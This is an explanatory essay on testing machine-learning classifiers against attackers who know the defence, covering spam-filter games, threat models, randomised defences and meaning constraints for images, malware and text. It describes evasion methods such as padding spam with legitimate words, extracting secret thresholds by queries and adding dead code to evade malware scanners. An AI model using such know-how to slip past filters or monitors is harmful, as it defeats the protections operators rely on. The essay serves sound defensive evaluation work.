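# Testing machine-learning classifiers against an attacker who has read the defence

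## Classifier scores and the order of moves

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A machine-learning classifier learns its sorting rule from labelled examples, rather than following rules written by hand as older programs did. Organisations use such classifiers to block spam, catch malicious software, recognise objects in photographs and screen the inputs and outputs of language models. In many of these uses, somebody benefits when the classifier makes a mistake. A spammer, for example, will reword an advertisement until the mail filter classifies it as ordinary mail. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and defences against them.

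A demanding test of a defence uses a second-mover attacker, who knows how the classifier works and chooses inputs after the defender has fixed it. In the usual, much less demanding test of a spam filter, a developer runs the filter on labelled mail set aside for the purpose and counts the errors, assuming that future mail will resemble the sample. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, and pointed out that this assumption is flawed because the mail changes in response to the filter. Learning methods that adjust to gradual change do not solve this problem, because they allow the data to vary with time but not in response to the classifier.

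### Scores, thresholds and gradients

Most classifiers compute a number, the score, and compare it with a threshold. A spam filter flags a message whose score is at or above the threshold and delivers the rest. Dalvi and colleagues used naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam, which starts by counting how often each word occurs in known spam and in known legitimate mail. The score is a sum of logarithms, with one term for each feature (the presence or absence of a particular word) and one for how common spam is overall:

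score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + sum over features of log [P(feature | spam) / P(feature | legitimate)]

A word typical of spam pushes the score up, and a word typical of honest mail pulls it down.

The threshold follows from the penalties for the two kinds of error. In the experiments a correct decision scored 1 and a missed spam scored −1, while a blocked legitimate message scored −10, −100 or −1,000. With a penalty of 10, the filter should flag a message only when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 85%. With a penalty of 1,000, the required probability is 99.8%. This caution helps the spammer, because even before anyone had disguised any messages, the filter missed 94 of 481 spams when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10 and 165 when it was 1,000.

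An attacker who can read the score looks for the changes that lower it fastest. For inputs that vary smoothly, such as the pixels in an image, the attacker can use the gradient, which lists the rate at which the score changes with each part of the input. A word is either present or absent, so the attacker instead uses the change in the score when the word is added. Suppose a spam message scores 4.0 against a threshold of 1.7, and three words missing from it would change the score by −1.1, −0.8 and −0.6. Adding all three lowers the score to 1.5, and the message gets through. In naive Bayes, these changes add up regardless of what else the message contains, so the spammer can read the weights once and know which words to add first. A neural network's gradient differs from one input to the next, so the attacker has to take a small step, compute the gradient again and repeat.

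The reworded spam is an adversarial example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for any input that an attacker has designed to make a model make a mistake. Much of the literature uses it only for an input made by slightly changing one that the model had handled correctly. The broad definition suits spam better, because a spammer doesn't need to stay close to an old message.

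### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Two figures summarise how an attack went. The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attacker reaches its goal. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, define the second as a probability over inputs x with true label y:

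robust accuracy = P [for every x′ within distance ε of x, the classifier's answer on x′ is y]

An input counts as correct only if no permitted change makes the classifier err, and a test that tries only some of these changes may miss one that does. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and the attack's measured success rate is a lower bound.

The spam experiment shows how much attack success rate and robust accuracy can differ. The corpus held 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. At the lowest penalty, the filter missed 94 unaltered spams and wrongly flagged 2 legitimate messages. Dalvi and colleagues then gave the spammer full knowledge of the filter and let it add as many as 20 words to each spam. All 481 spams got through, an attack success rate of 100%. The filter still classified 2,410 of the 2,893 messages correctly,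 a robust accuracy of 83%, because most of the corpus was legitimate mail, which the spammer did not alter. Robust accuracy on the spam alone was zero, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the attacker could change.

The rules for changing a message also affect the spammer's success rate. When the spammer could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a lexical database, 408 of the 481 spams (85%) got through.

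### Two filters and two phrasings

A toy example isolates the effect of who moves first. A defender has two filters but can run only one, and a spammer has two phrasings of the same advertisement. The table gives the share of messages that get through.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing 1 | 10% | 90% |
| Phrasing 2 | 90% | 10% |

If the spammer commits first, the defender sees the phrasing and picks filter A against phrasing 1 or filter B against phrasing 2. Either way, 10% of the spam gets through. If the defender commits first, the spammer picks the phrasing that the chosen filter misses, and 90% gets through. The filters and phrasings are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from who can see the other side's choice.

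The defender's third option is to choose the filter for each message by tossing a fair coin and keeping the result secret. Phrasing 1 then has a 10% chance of getting through half the time and a 90% chance the other half, which averages to 50%, and the same holds for phrasing 2. A biased coin does worse because if it picks filter A 70% of the time, for example, the spammer will use phrasing 2, which gets through 66% of the time. The coin helps only if the result stays secret, because a spammer who learns it before writing can again get through 90% of the time.

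For the general statement, let V(a, d) be the success rate of attack a against defence d. The attacker wants V high and the defender wants it low. Then

max over a of [min over d of V(a, d)] ≤ min over d of [max over a of V(a, d)]

The attacker commits first and the defender answers on the left side, and the order is reversed on the right. The inequality holds because, for any attack a′ and any defence d′, the lowest value a defender can force against a′ is at most V(a′, d′), which is at most the highest value an attacker can reach against d′. This is true of every pair, so it is true of the attack that maximises the left side and the defence that minimises the right side.

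The same reasoning explains why moving second never hurts in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A second mover can always ignore what it has seen and play the move it would have opened with. The left side of the inequality is already calculated using the opponent's most damaging reply to that move, so the second mover does at least as well as it would have by going first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the two sides of the inequality are equal only when a Nash equilibrium exists, meaning a pair of choices that neither player would change alone. Without the coin, the two-filter table has no such pair, and the two sides differ by 80 percentage points.

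Gao and colleagues proved that the same ordering holds for neural networks of a given size and a finite set of training inputs. The classifier's loss is highest when the classifier commits first, lowest when the attacker does, and in between when both sides randomise in secret. Their proof allows the three values to be equal, and their example of a strict gap is a two-by-two table much like the one above. Only an attack on a real network can show how wide the gap is for that network.

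There is some evidence for spam. After the added-words attack had got all 481 spam messages past the original filter, Dalvi and colleagues built a new one that estimated how likely it was that the spammer had produced each incoming message by disguising another spam. Misses fell from 481 to 93, slightly below the 94 that the original filter had let through with no attack at all. But the spammer was still targeting the old filter, so the 93 misses correspond to the 10% in the table and provide little evidence of how the new filter would perform against someone who had studied it. When Dalvi and colleagues continued the game for more rounds, the filter's average payoff kept swinging between two values. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and once they had disappeared from spam, the filter stopped treating them as suspicious.

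### When one side's gain is not the other's loss

Spam is not strictly a zero-sum game. Each change to a message takes the spammer effort, and the defender loses far more from a blocked invoice than the spammer gains from it. In such games, the argument for moving second does not hold. A defender responding to a committed attacker chooses what is best for itself, which may not be what harms the attacker most, so the attacker can sometimes gain by committing first and influencing the response.

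Zrnic and colleagues studied the order of moves between a decision-maker who trains a model and people who adjust their features to get better predictions. They argue that the side that updates faster moves second. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers respond to it and so move second. If the filter retrains every few hours while spammers change their messages once a week, the filter moves second, because the result of a week's mailing depends mostly on the retrained filter and a sensible spammer plans for the retraining.

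In one of their results, the decision-maker fits a linear regression, and people can shift their features by at most B to raise the number the model predicts for them. If the model is fixed first, everyone shifts by the full B, because the prediction keeps rising with the shift. If the people move first, a larger shift leads the decision-maker to fit a model that gives the features less weight. The predicted gain from a shift of size s is then proportional to s / (1 + s²), which peaks at s = 1, so people permitted a shift of 2 stop at 1. Taking the true effect of the features to have size 1, their gain is 0.5 when they move first and 0.4 when the model comes first, while the part of the decision-maker's loss caused by shifting is 0.25 instead of 0.4. Both sides therefore do better when the people move first, though the order makes no difference if the permitted shift is 1 or less.

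A second result uses a setting closer to spam filtering, in which a logistic regression separates two classes and only members of one class disguise themselves. Again, neither side does worse when the disguisers move first. In simulations with a permitted shift of 2, both sides gained clearly from this order when half or nine-tenths of the population could disguise itself, but the advantage disappeared when only a tenth could.

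This result gives a defender a reason to retrain quickly, but it is less reassuring than it may seem. It assumes attackers who care about their average score and anticipate the retraining, whereas a spammer cares about scoring below a threshold. A second-mover test avoids the question of equilibrium by fixing one filter and looking for the best attack against it. That task is well defined whether or not the wider game is zero-sum.

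### From added words to neural networks

Cryptographers have long made the second-mover assumption. In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The principle also applies to classifiers, but an ordinary classifier has no equivalent of a cipher's key, a small secret that its owner can quickly replace. The classifier's weights are the system itself, which the attacker is assumed to know. The hidden coin in the two-filter example is about the closest thing to a key.

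Early spammers padded their messages with random dictionary words or chunks of neutral prose, without knowing the system they were trying to evade. Paul Graham's essay *So Far, So Good* explains that this achieved little because a random word is about as likely to occur in spam as in legitimate mail. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu tested the tactic on two filters, using one short spam that both caught and making 1,000 padded versions of it for each number of added words. One filter, CRM114, caught every version. The other, SpamBayes, has an "unsure" band between spam and legitimate mail. With 100 dictionary words added, it passed none of the 1,000 versions as legitimate but marked 978 as unsure. With 100 words from a list of common English words, it passed 943 as legitimate. One short spam is a weak basis for general claims, and Wittel and Wu called for a larger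 trial.

At a conference on spam in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed a more effective, targeted attack. He used one machine-learning filter to learn which added words would get a message past another. In a newsgroup post the next month, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) described a variant that took less effort, in which he collected uncommon words from web pages near his own e-mail address. His filter associated about 40% of them only with legitimate mail. He blamed the filters for being naive, because they count a good word in a message's favour wherever it appears.

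Dalvi and colleagues modelled this contest mathematically later that year, assuming a spammer who knew every parameter of the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge an unrealistic assumption, but showed how an attacker could reverse-engineer enough of a linear spam filter to attack it anyway. These early targets were simple, and as late as 2013 many researchers hoped that more complex classifiers, including neural networks, would hold up better. Battista Biggio and others showed that attacks that followed the gradient could defeat these too. Christian Szegedy and colleagues then found that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a leading classifier mislabel it. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues cited 70 papers that treated resistance to such small changes as a gain in security.

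Some of those defences were detectors, which try to recognise adversarial examples by their statistics. They worked against the attacks that existed at the time, but Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later broke many of them. Gilmer and colleagues trace the episode to confusion about who moves first. They start with an attack procedure that does not use the defender's model. It takes a source input, and perhaps some random numbers, and returns an altered input. Repeated runs produce inputs from one fixed distribution, just as padding messages with common English words produces a recognisable kind of message. A defender can collect samples from that distribution and train a new model that does better on further samples from it. If the procedure does use the model, every change to the model also changes the attack's output, so the defender has no fixed distribution to learn.

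The argument shows that a defender can improve detection against a known procedure, but not that detection can be perfect. The defender needs samples, and if the altered inputs look enough like unaltered ones, catching them will mean flagging unaltered ones too. The argument still explains why a good result against a fixed attack set is weak evidence of security. A fixed attack set consists of inputs or a procedure chosen without regard to the defence under test, and a detector can do well against it by learning patterns specific to one attack. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack for a particular defence once that defence is fully specified, and will change those patterns first.

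## Writing down what the attacker knows, wants and may do

An adaptive attack refutes a defence only if the attacker keeps to limits that the defender accepted beforehand. Those limits make up the threat model, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines as a formal statement of when a system is meant to be secure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, if a company says only that its spam filter resists attack, a critic can refute the claim by breaking into the mail server and editing the filter's weights, and the company can dismiss any subtler attack as unfair.

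### Goal, access and budget

An attacker may want any error or a particular one. An untargeted attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack has to produce a label chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, so an attacker shows more by succeeding at them, while a defender shows more by resisting untargeted ones. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because an untargeted attack there can succeed through an error that means little, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman. With malware and spam, the attacker usually benefits only when the filter lets a harmful item through.

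Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking whether the attacker needs the classifier to make an error. A fraudster who can telephone the victim doesn't need to get past the mail filter, so a test of the filter would miss much of the risk.

The next entry is the attacker's capabilities. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), lists six, including control of the training data, the model's parameters and the source code. A second-mover attacker normally has only two of them, the ability to alter the inputs it submits and to query the model. It may have a complete copy of the classifier and still be unable to change the one in service.

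The threat model should state how many queries the attacker may make and whether the attacker sees the score or only the decision. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that researchers use "black box" inconsistently and should spell out the access they allow. An attacker can also use queries to learn about the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes staged attacks, in which the attacker first reverse-engineers the model and then attacks it with white-box knowledge. Withholding the weights may therefore conceal very little from an attacker who can make unlimited queries.

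Limits on queries are often realistic, because the operator of a service can count them, and Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Limits on the attacker's own computing are harder to justify, because few real attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Carlini and colleagues add that a threat model must not restrict the method an attacker uses. *Improved Algorithms for White-Box Adversarial Streams* (2023) has a definition that satisfies this rule: an algorithm is robust if no attacker with running time T, whatever its method, can make it answer wrongly with more than negligible probability.

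The threat model must also state who moves first and whether either side may move again. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, many papers never mention the order, although an attacker can have full knowledge of the defence only if the defender has already moved. A test result applies to only one week's filter if the defender retrains every week. If the attacker can resend a rejected message, the chance of success on a single attempt understates the danger.

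### Three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner defined three attackers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which examined ten detectors for adversarial images. The zero-knowledge attacker has the image classifier but does not know that a detector is in use. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained parameters nor the exact training data. The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the parameters and tries to fool the classifier and the detector together.

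The test depends on how much the attacker knows. For a zero-knowledge attacker, the tester attacks the classifier alone and checks whether the detector catches the results. For a perfect-knowledge attacker, the tester builds a new attack on the combined classifier and detector. For a limited-knowledge attacker, the tester trains a substitute detector the same way on separate data of similar size and quality, attacks it with full access, and tries the resulting images on the real system.

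Carlini and Wagner considered the limited-knowledge test interesting only when the zero-knowledge attack had failed and the perfect-knowledge attack had succeeded. If an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists can evade it, so can one who knows its design, and if an attacker who has its parameters fails, one without them should fail too. The second inference is safe only if the tester found the best perfect-knowledge attack. When a defence hides its gradients, adversarial images made on a substitute model sometimes succeed where a direct attack fails.

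NIST uses different terms. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, and NIST counts adaptive attacks that take account of the defences as white-box. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query the model. A gray-box attacker falls in between, for example by knowing the architecture but not the parameters. The table compares the two schemes for a detector that is separate from the classifier.

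| Attacker | Classifier's parameters | Detector's design | Detector's parameters | Nearest NIST term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | Known | Unknown | Unknown | Gray-box |
| Limited-knowledge | Known | Known | Unknown | Gray-box |
| Perfect-knowledge | Known | Known | Known | White-box |

The labels can easily mislead. The zero-knowledge attacker has white-box access to the classifier, so a paper could call a test with this attacker white-box even though the attack ignores the defence. Carlini and Wagner call their limited-knowledge attack black-box, which would not fit NIST's definition. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, a "zero-knowledge" attacker by contrast has no substantial knowledge of the features, learning algorithm or training data, but can query the complete system and learn from its answers. A reviewer should disregard the label and ask what the attacker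 knew about each component.

Passing the zero-knowledge test is weak evidence. Carlini and colleagues call it a bare minimum. They report that the researchers who wrote the 2017 paper regret not making this explicit and discourage others from citing the paper to justify testing only against an unaware attacker.

### The mechanism and the secret

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defender to keep a key secret, so the threat model has to specify what counts as a key. The attacker knows everything else, including the design, the code, the weights and the rule for making any random choices. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can replace it efficiently after a leak and an attacker cannot extract any information about it by querying the system.

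A fixed random number added to every score fails the second condition. Suppose an attacker with the weights calculates that a message should score 2.3, and the filter returns 2.9. The attacker has found the secret number, 0.6, with one query. A secret threshold is not much better. An attacker who knows that it lies between 0 and 8, and who can write messages with any score, can send one that scores at the midpoint and see whether the filter flags or delivers it. Each such query halves the remaining range, so ten queries narrow it to less than 0.01.

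A random choice that the filter makes afresh for each message can satisfy both conditions. By the usual convention, which Athalye and colleagues follow, the attacker knows the distribution of this test-time randomness but not the draw, like the spammer in the two-filter example. The attacker can therefore run its own copy of the defence with many draws and look for an input that succeeds on most of them. Even a very large number of possible draws may add little protection because, as Carlini and colleagues observe, attackers can often overcome the randomness by finding an input that works on a moderate number of draws.

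Algorithm theory makes similar distinctions for online algorithms, which must answer each request before the next one arrives. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm's code but none of its random results. An adaptive online adversary sees earlier results but has to choose each request before the algorithm responds to it. An adaptive offline adversary knows even the future random numbers, and randomness gives no protection against it. The convention for classifiers corresponds to the oblivious adversary when the attacker submits a single input, and to the adaptive online adversary when the attacker can query the real system repeatedly.

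*The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (2022) gives the repeated attacker more information. It concerns streaming algorithms, which process data as a sequence of updates. In each round the attacker chooses an update, then the algorithm draws fresh random bits and responds. The attacker then sees the response, the bits and the algorithm's entire internal state. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) uses the same order of moves. The 2022 paper notes that earlier algorithms, built to withstand attackers who see only the responses, fail completely once the internal state is visible. If a classifier's defender draws one random seed at start-up and reuses it for every input, an attacker of this kind would see the seed after the first round. If the defender instead made a fresh draw for each input, the attacker would have to choose the input before seeing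 the draw. A threat model for a randomised defence should therefore record how often the defence draws new random bits.

In the 2022 paper, "oblivious" describes data fixed in advance without regard to the algorithm's design. This is closer to a fixed attack set than to an attacker who has read the code.

### Average attacks and the best attack for each input

Let A be the set of attacks available, a(x) the input that attack a makes from x, and h the classifier's decision. Let S equal 1 if the decision is one the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines vulnerability to an adaptive attacker as

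adaptive vulnerability = average over x of [max over a in A of S(h(a(x)))]

The attacker picks the best attack separately for each input. For a fixed attack set, the tester instead draws attacks from a distribution that does not depend on the input:

average vulnerability = average over x and a of [S(h(a(x)))]

A third quantity uses the single attack that does best across all the inputs. It is at least as high as the average. It is no higher than the adaptive figure, because the best attack for each input does at least as well on that input as any one attack chosen beforehand. A small invented example shows how much the three can differ.

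| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Attack B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Attack C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

The three attacks have an average success rate of 42%, and the best one reaches 50%, but an attacker who chooses which attack to use for each message gets all four messages through. If the tester adds a useless fourth attack, the average falls to 31% although the filter is no safer. The success rate of the attacker who chooses stays at 100%, and adding attacks can never lower it.

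Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-input calculation for this reason, though they find that the result for the worst single attack is often close to it in practice. They also show that random testing can reveal little about rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

If A contains every permitted change and any error counts as success, adaptive vulnerability is one minus robust accuracy, and a measured figure is again only a lower bound. For a randomised defence, S becomes the probability of success over the defence's random draws. The attacker picks the attack that maximises this probability before the defence draws. Taking the maximum after each draw would describe an attacker who knows the draw.

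### A complete statement for one spam filter

The following threat model and claim are for an imaginary company's filter.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Defence | One version of a neural-network filter that flags messages scoring 1.7 or more |
| Starting inputs | 500 spam messages that the filter normally flags |
| Goal | Delivery of the spam; blocking legitimate mail does not count |
| Knowledge | Design, code, weights, threshold and training data |
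| Secret | Which tenth of the words the filter drops at random before scoring, with a new draw for every message |
| Permitted changes | Up to 20 added or replaced words, with the offer and the link intact |
| Access | Unlimited use of a private copy; one delivery attempt per message on the live filter |
| Computing budget | One day on one graphics processor per message |
| Further moves | None: the company does not retrain and the spammer does not resend |
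| Claim | The average chance of delivery is at most 10%, and the filter flags at most 0.1% of legitimate mail |

One attack that obeys these limits and raises the average chance of delivery above 10% refutes the claim. The tester should estimate that chance with fresh draws, because a message can succeed on the draws used in the search and fail on others. An attack that adds 40 words does not refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues don't count such results as breaks, but consider them useful because they may show that a defence has limited practical value.

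The ban on resending is the least realistic entry, since sending more copies costs a spammer almost nothing. If each message has a 10% chance of delivery and the filter draws independently each time, a spammer who sends ten copies has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The filter could therefore be poor even if the company accurately reports a 10% delivery rate for single messages.

### Repairing two vague claims

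Suppose a vendor says its malware scanner is "robust to adversarial examples". This claim gives no figure to test and sets no limit on the attacker. A testable version would be: "We start with 1,000 malicious programs that the scanner flags. An attacker who has our code and weights, and a day of computing for each program, may change the programs in any way that preserves their malicious behaviour. At most 20% will get past the scanner when its threshold is set to flag 0.1% of harmless programs."

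A second vendor claims, "Our detector catches 99% of adversarial images in the black-box setting." The images could have come from someone who had never heard of the detector, and "black-box" could mean no queries or a million. The claim also needs a false-alarm rate, because a detector that flagged every image would catch 100%. The repaired version uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes: "We start with 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that our system labels correctly. The attacker knows the design and training method of the classifier and detector, but not their parameters or exact training data. The attacker may make 10,000 queries per image, seeing only the label or a rejection, and may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. At most 5% of the images will end up with a wrong label and no flag, while the detector flags at most 1% of unaltered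 images." Rotating a picture would usually exceed the limit on colour changes, so an attack that succeeded that way would not disprove the claim.

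## Deciding which changes keep the meaning of an input

A spammer can get past any working filter by replacing the advertisement with a note about lunch. The filter is right to deliver the note, and nobody sees the advertisement. An attack therefore succeeds only if the changed input still carries the content or function that the attacker needs. This requirement is the meaning constraint. Without it, every classifier that lets anything through would fail the test.

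The measured attack success rate is a lower bound on the true rate only if every counted success satisfies the constraint. If the tester counts garbled messages as successes, the measured rate may be too high, and a defender may discard a good filter. The test will also miss successful attacks if the constraint excludes changes that a real attacker would make.

### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues use the term "action space" for the set of inputs that an attacker may submit, and distinguish five kinds.

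| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | A photograph with invisible changes to its pixels |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A television advertisement that makes a voice assistant place an order |
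| Content-constrained input | Anything with the required content or function | An e-mail that delivers an advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Any object that unlocks a stolen phone through its face recognition |

The right action space depends partly on who else sees or hears the input. People watching the illegal stream want the attack to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture. Someone sitting near the voice assistant might cancel the order, so the advertisement has to sound innocent. The phone thief has no audience and can use any input. If it unlocks the phone, the classifier has made an error, because the thief isn't the owner.

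Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need to make the changed input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. A subtle change may help an attacker deny the attack or keep using it for longer, but if the subtle change fails, the attacker can try a more visible one.

The test of the imaginary company's spam filter started from 500 existing messages and kept the offer and link intact, so its action space was content-preserving. It also had a limit of 20 words. A real spammer could write a new message around the same offer, so a low delivery rate in that test would be little evidence of how well the filter stops freshly written spam.

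### Distances between images

Tests on images usually replace the meaning constraint with a perturbation budget, the largest change that the threat model allows under a stated distance. If δ lists the change to each value in the image, the two most common distances are

L-infinity distance = largest absolute value in δ

L2 distance = square root of the sum of the squares of the values in δ

If one value rises by 3, another falls by 4 and the rest stay the same, the L-infinity distance is 4 and the L2 distance is 5.

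Whether a change counts as large can depend on which of the two distances is used. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values on a scale of 0 to 255. Changing every value by 8 gives an L-infinity distance of 8 and an L2 distance of about 443. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 255 each, which gives an L-infinity distance of 255 and an L2 distance of about 442. The two changes are almost equal in L2 distance, but the second is about 32 times larger in L-infinity distance.

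L-infinity and L2 distance don't measure changes in meaning. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving a picture sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a person but usually produces a large distance. Suppose the left half of a CIFAR-10 picture is black and the right half is white. Moving it one pixel to the right turns a column of 32 white pixels black, which gives an L-infinity distance of 255 and an L2 distance of about 2,498. That L2 distance is more than five times the distance from changing every value by 8, though the picture still shows the same thing.

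Changing an input by a small distance can also change its meaning. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered 100 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to make people read a different digit. Their program searched for a similar image of another digit, aligned the two and moved the original towards it within the allowed distance. They also made some of the changes by hand. They counted an attempt as successful if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit.

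| Largest change to a pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1 | Digit changed by the program | Digit changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A standard robustness test scores such images wrongly. If a 3 has been altered to look like a 5, the test's correct answer is still 3, so a classifier that answers 5 counts as beaten and one that answers 3 counts as robust. One of the classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues examined had a certificate, a proof that no change within a budget of 0.4 could alter its decision on 87% of the MNIST test images. On images altered by hand within that budget, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the budget was large enough to allow changes to the digit that people saw.

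A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose a distance measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Anyone could then classify images without error by keeping one labelled image per class and giving each new image the label of the nearest one. A budget can therefore only approximate the meaning constraint, and the tester should show people images at the edge of the budget before relying on the results.

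### Programs and documents that still work

The input to a malware classifier is usually a list of features, such as the permissions a program requests and the web addresses it contains. A tester can easily edit this list until the score falls below the threshold, but a working program with those features may not exist. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish attacks in the feature space, which change the list, from attacks in the problem space, which change the program itself. They set four conditions for problem-space attacks: the attacker must have the means to make the change, the object must keep its function, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code.

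The table shows how these conditions apply to Xu and colleagues' attack on malicious PDF files and to Pierazzi and colleagues' own attack on Android apps.

| Condition | PDF files | Android apps |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Adding and removing parts of the file's structure | Adding code from harmless apps |
| Preserved function | Malicious network activity continues in an isolated test system | The added code never runs |
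| Plausibility | A PDF reader can still open the file | The added code comes from real apps, and the altered app installs and starts |
| Resistance to preprocessing | Vulnerable to the removal of irrelevant features, such as the presence of fonts | Designed to survive the removal of redundant code |

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat a program's function as preserved if the original and modified versions both pass a set of tests. The tester also has to score the finished program, because code borrowed to add one feature often brings in others through the parameters and supporting code it needs, and these may raise or lower the score.

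The experiment used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. The targets were DREBIN, a linear classifier that checks which features an app contains, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker must change more features. The attacker had full knowledge of both. Before the attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of the malicious test apps and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. For each of these apps that the code-analysis software could process without an error, the attack produced a version that evaded detection. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds.

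The 100% success rate leaves out apps on which the software failed, so the rate over all attempted apps would be lower. Pierazzi and colleagues did only a basic check that the altered apps still worked, by running them on an emulator. The main evidence that the malicious behaviour survived is the attack's design, which adds code that never runs and removes nothing. This evidence is still stronger than for an earlier Android attack, which they say broke most of the apps it changed, making them useless to an attacker even if they got past a scanner.

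The result for Sec-SVM also shows why counting changed features can overstate security. The attacker had to change more features against this hardened classifier, which made the attack look much harder in the feature space. But one piece of borrowed code can supply several features at once, so the attack was not much harder to carry out.

### Word substitution and human judges

Text can't be run like a program to see whether it still works, so checking whether a change keeps its meaning ultimately depends on readers. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier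 changed its verdict from positive to negative, and a human reader might well do the same.

For each combination of attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples and asked ten people to rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on whether the changes preserved the original meaning. They proposed 4 as the minimum acceptable average. The TextFooler attack averaged 3.28 and the GeneticAttack attack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

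Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler's search with stricter rules. They raised the minimum similarity between each word and its replacement, and between the original and altered passages, to levels at which people generally agreed the meaning was intact. They also rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, strict rules | Attack success, original rules | Attack success, strict rules |
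|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Attack success fell by similar amounts on two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another, though nobody rated whether the changes kept the meaning of those inputs. The similarity rules caused most of the fall. Removing only the rule on swapped words raised success to between 53% and 87%, while removing only the grammar check raised it by less than two percentage points.

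These results undermine the original success rates, but they don't show that the classifiers were secure. Strict similarity rules can reject faithful rewordings along with bad ones, and neither attack rephrased whole sentences. The success rates under strict rules are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker who can write freely could achieve.

Loose constraints also distort comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but the apparent advantage came from more lenient constraints. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same strict constraints, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6%), although it needed far more queries.

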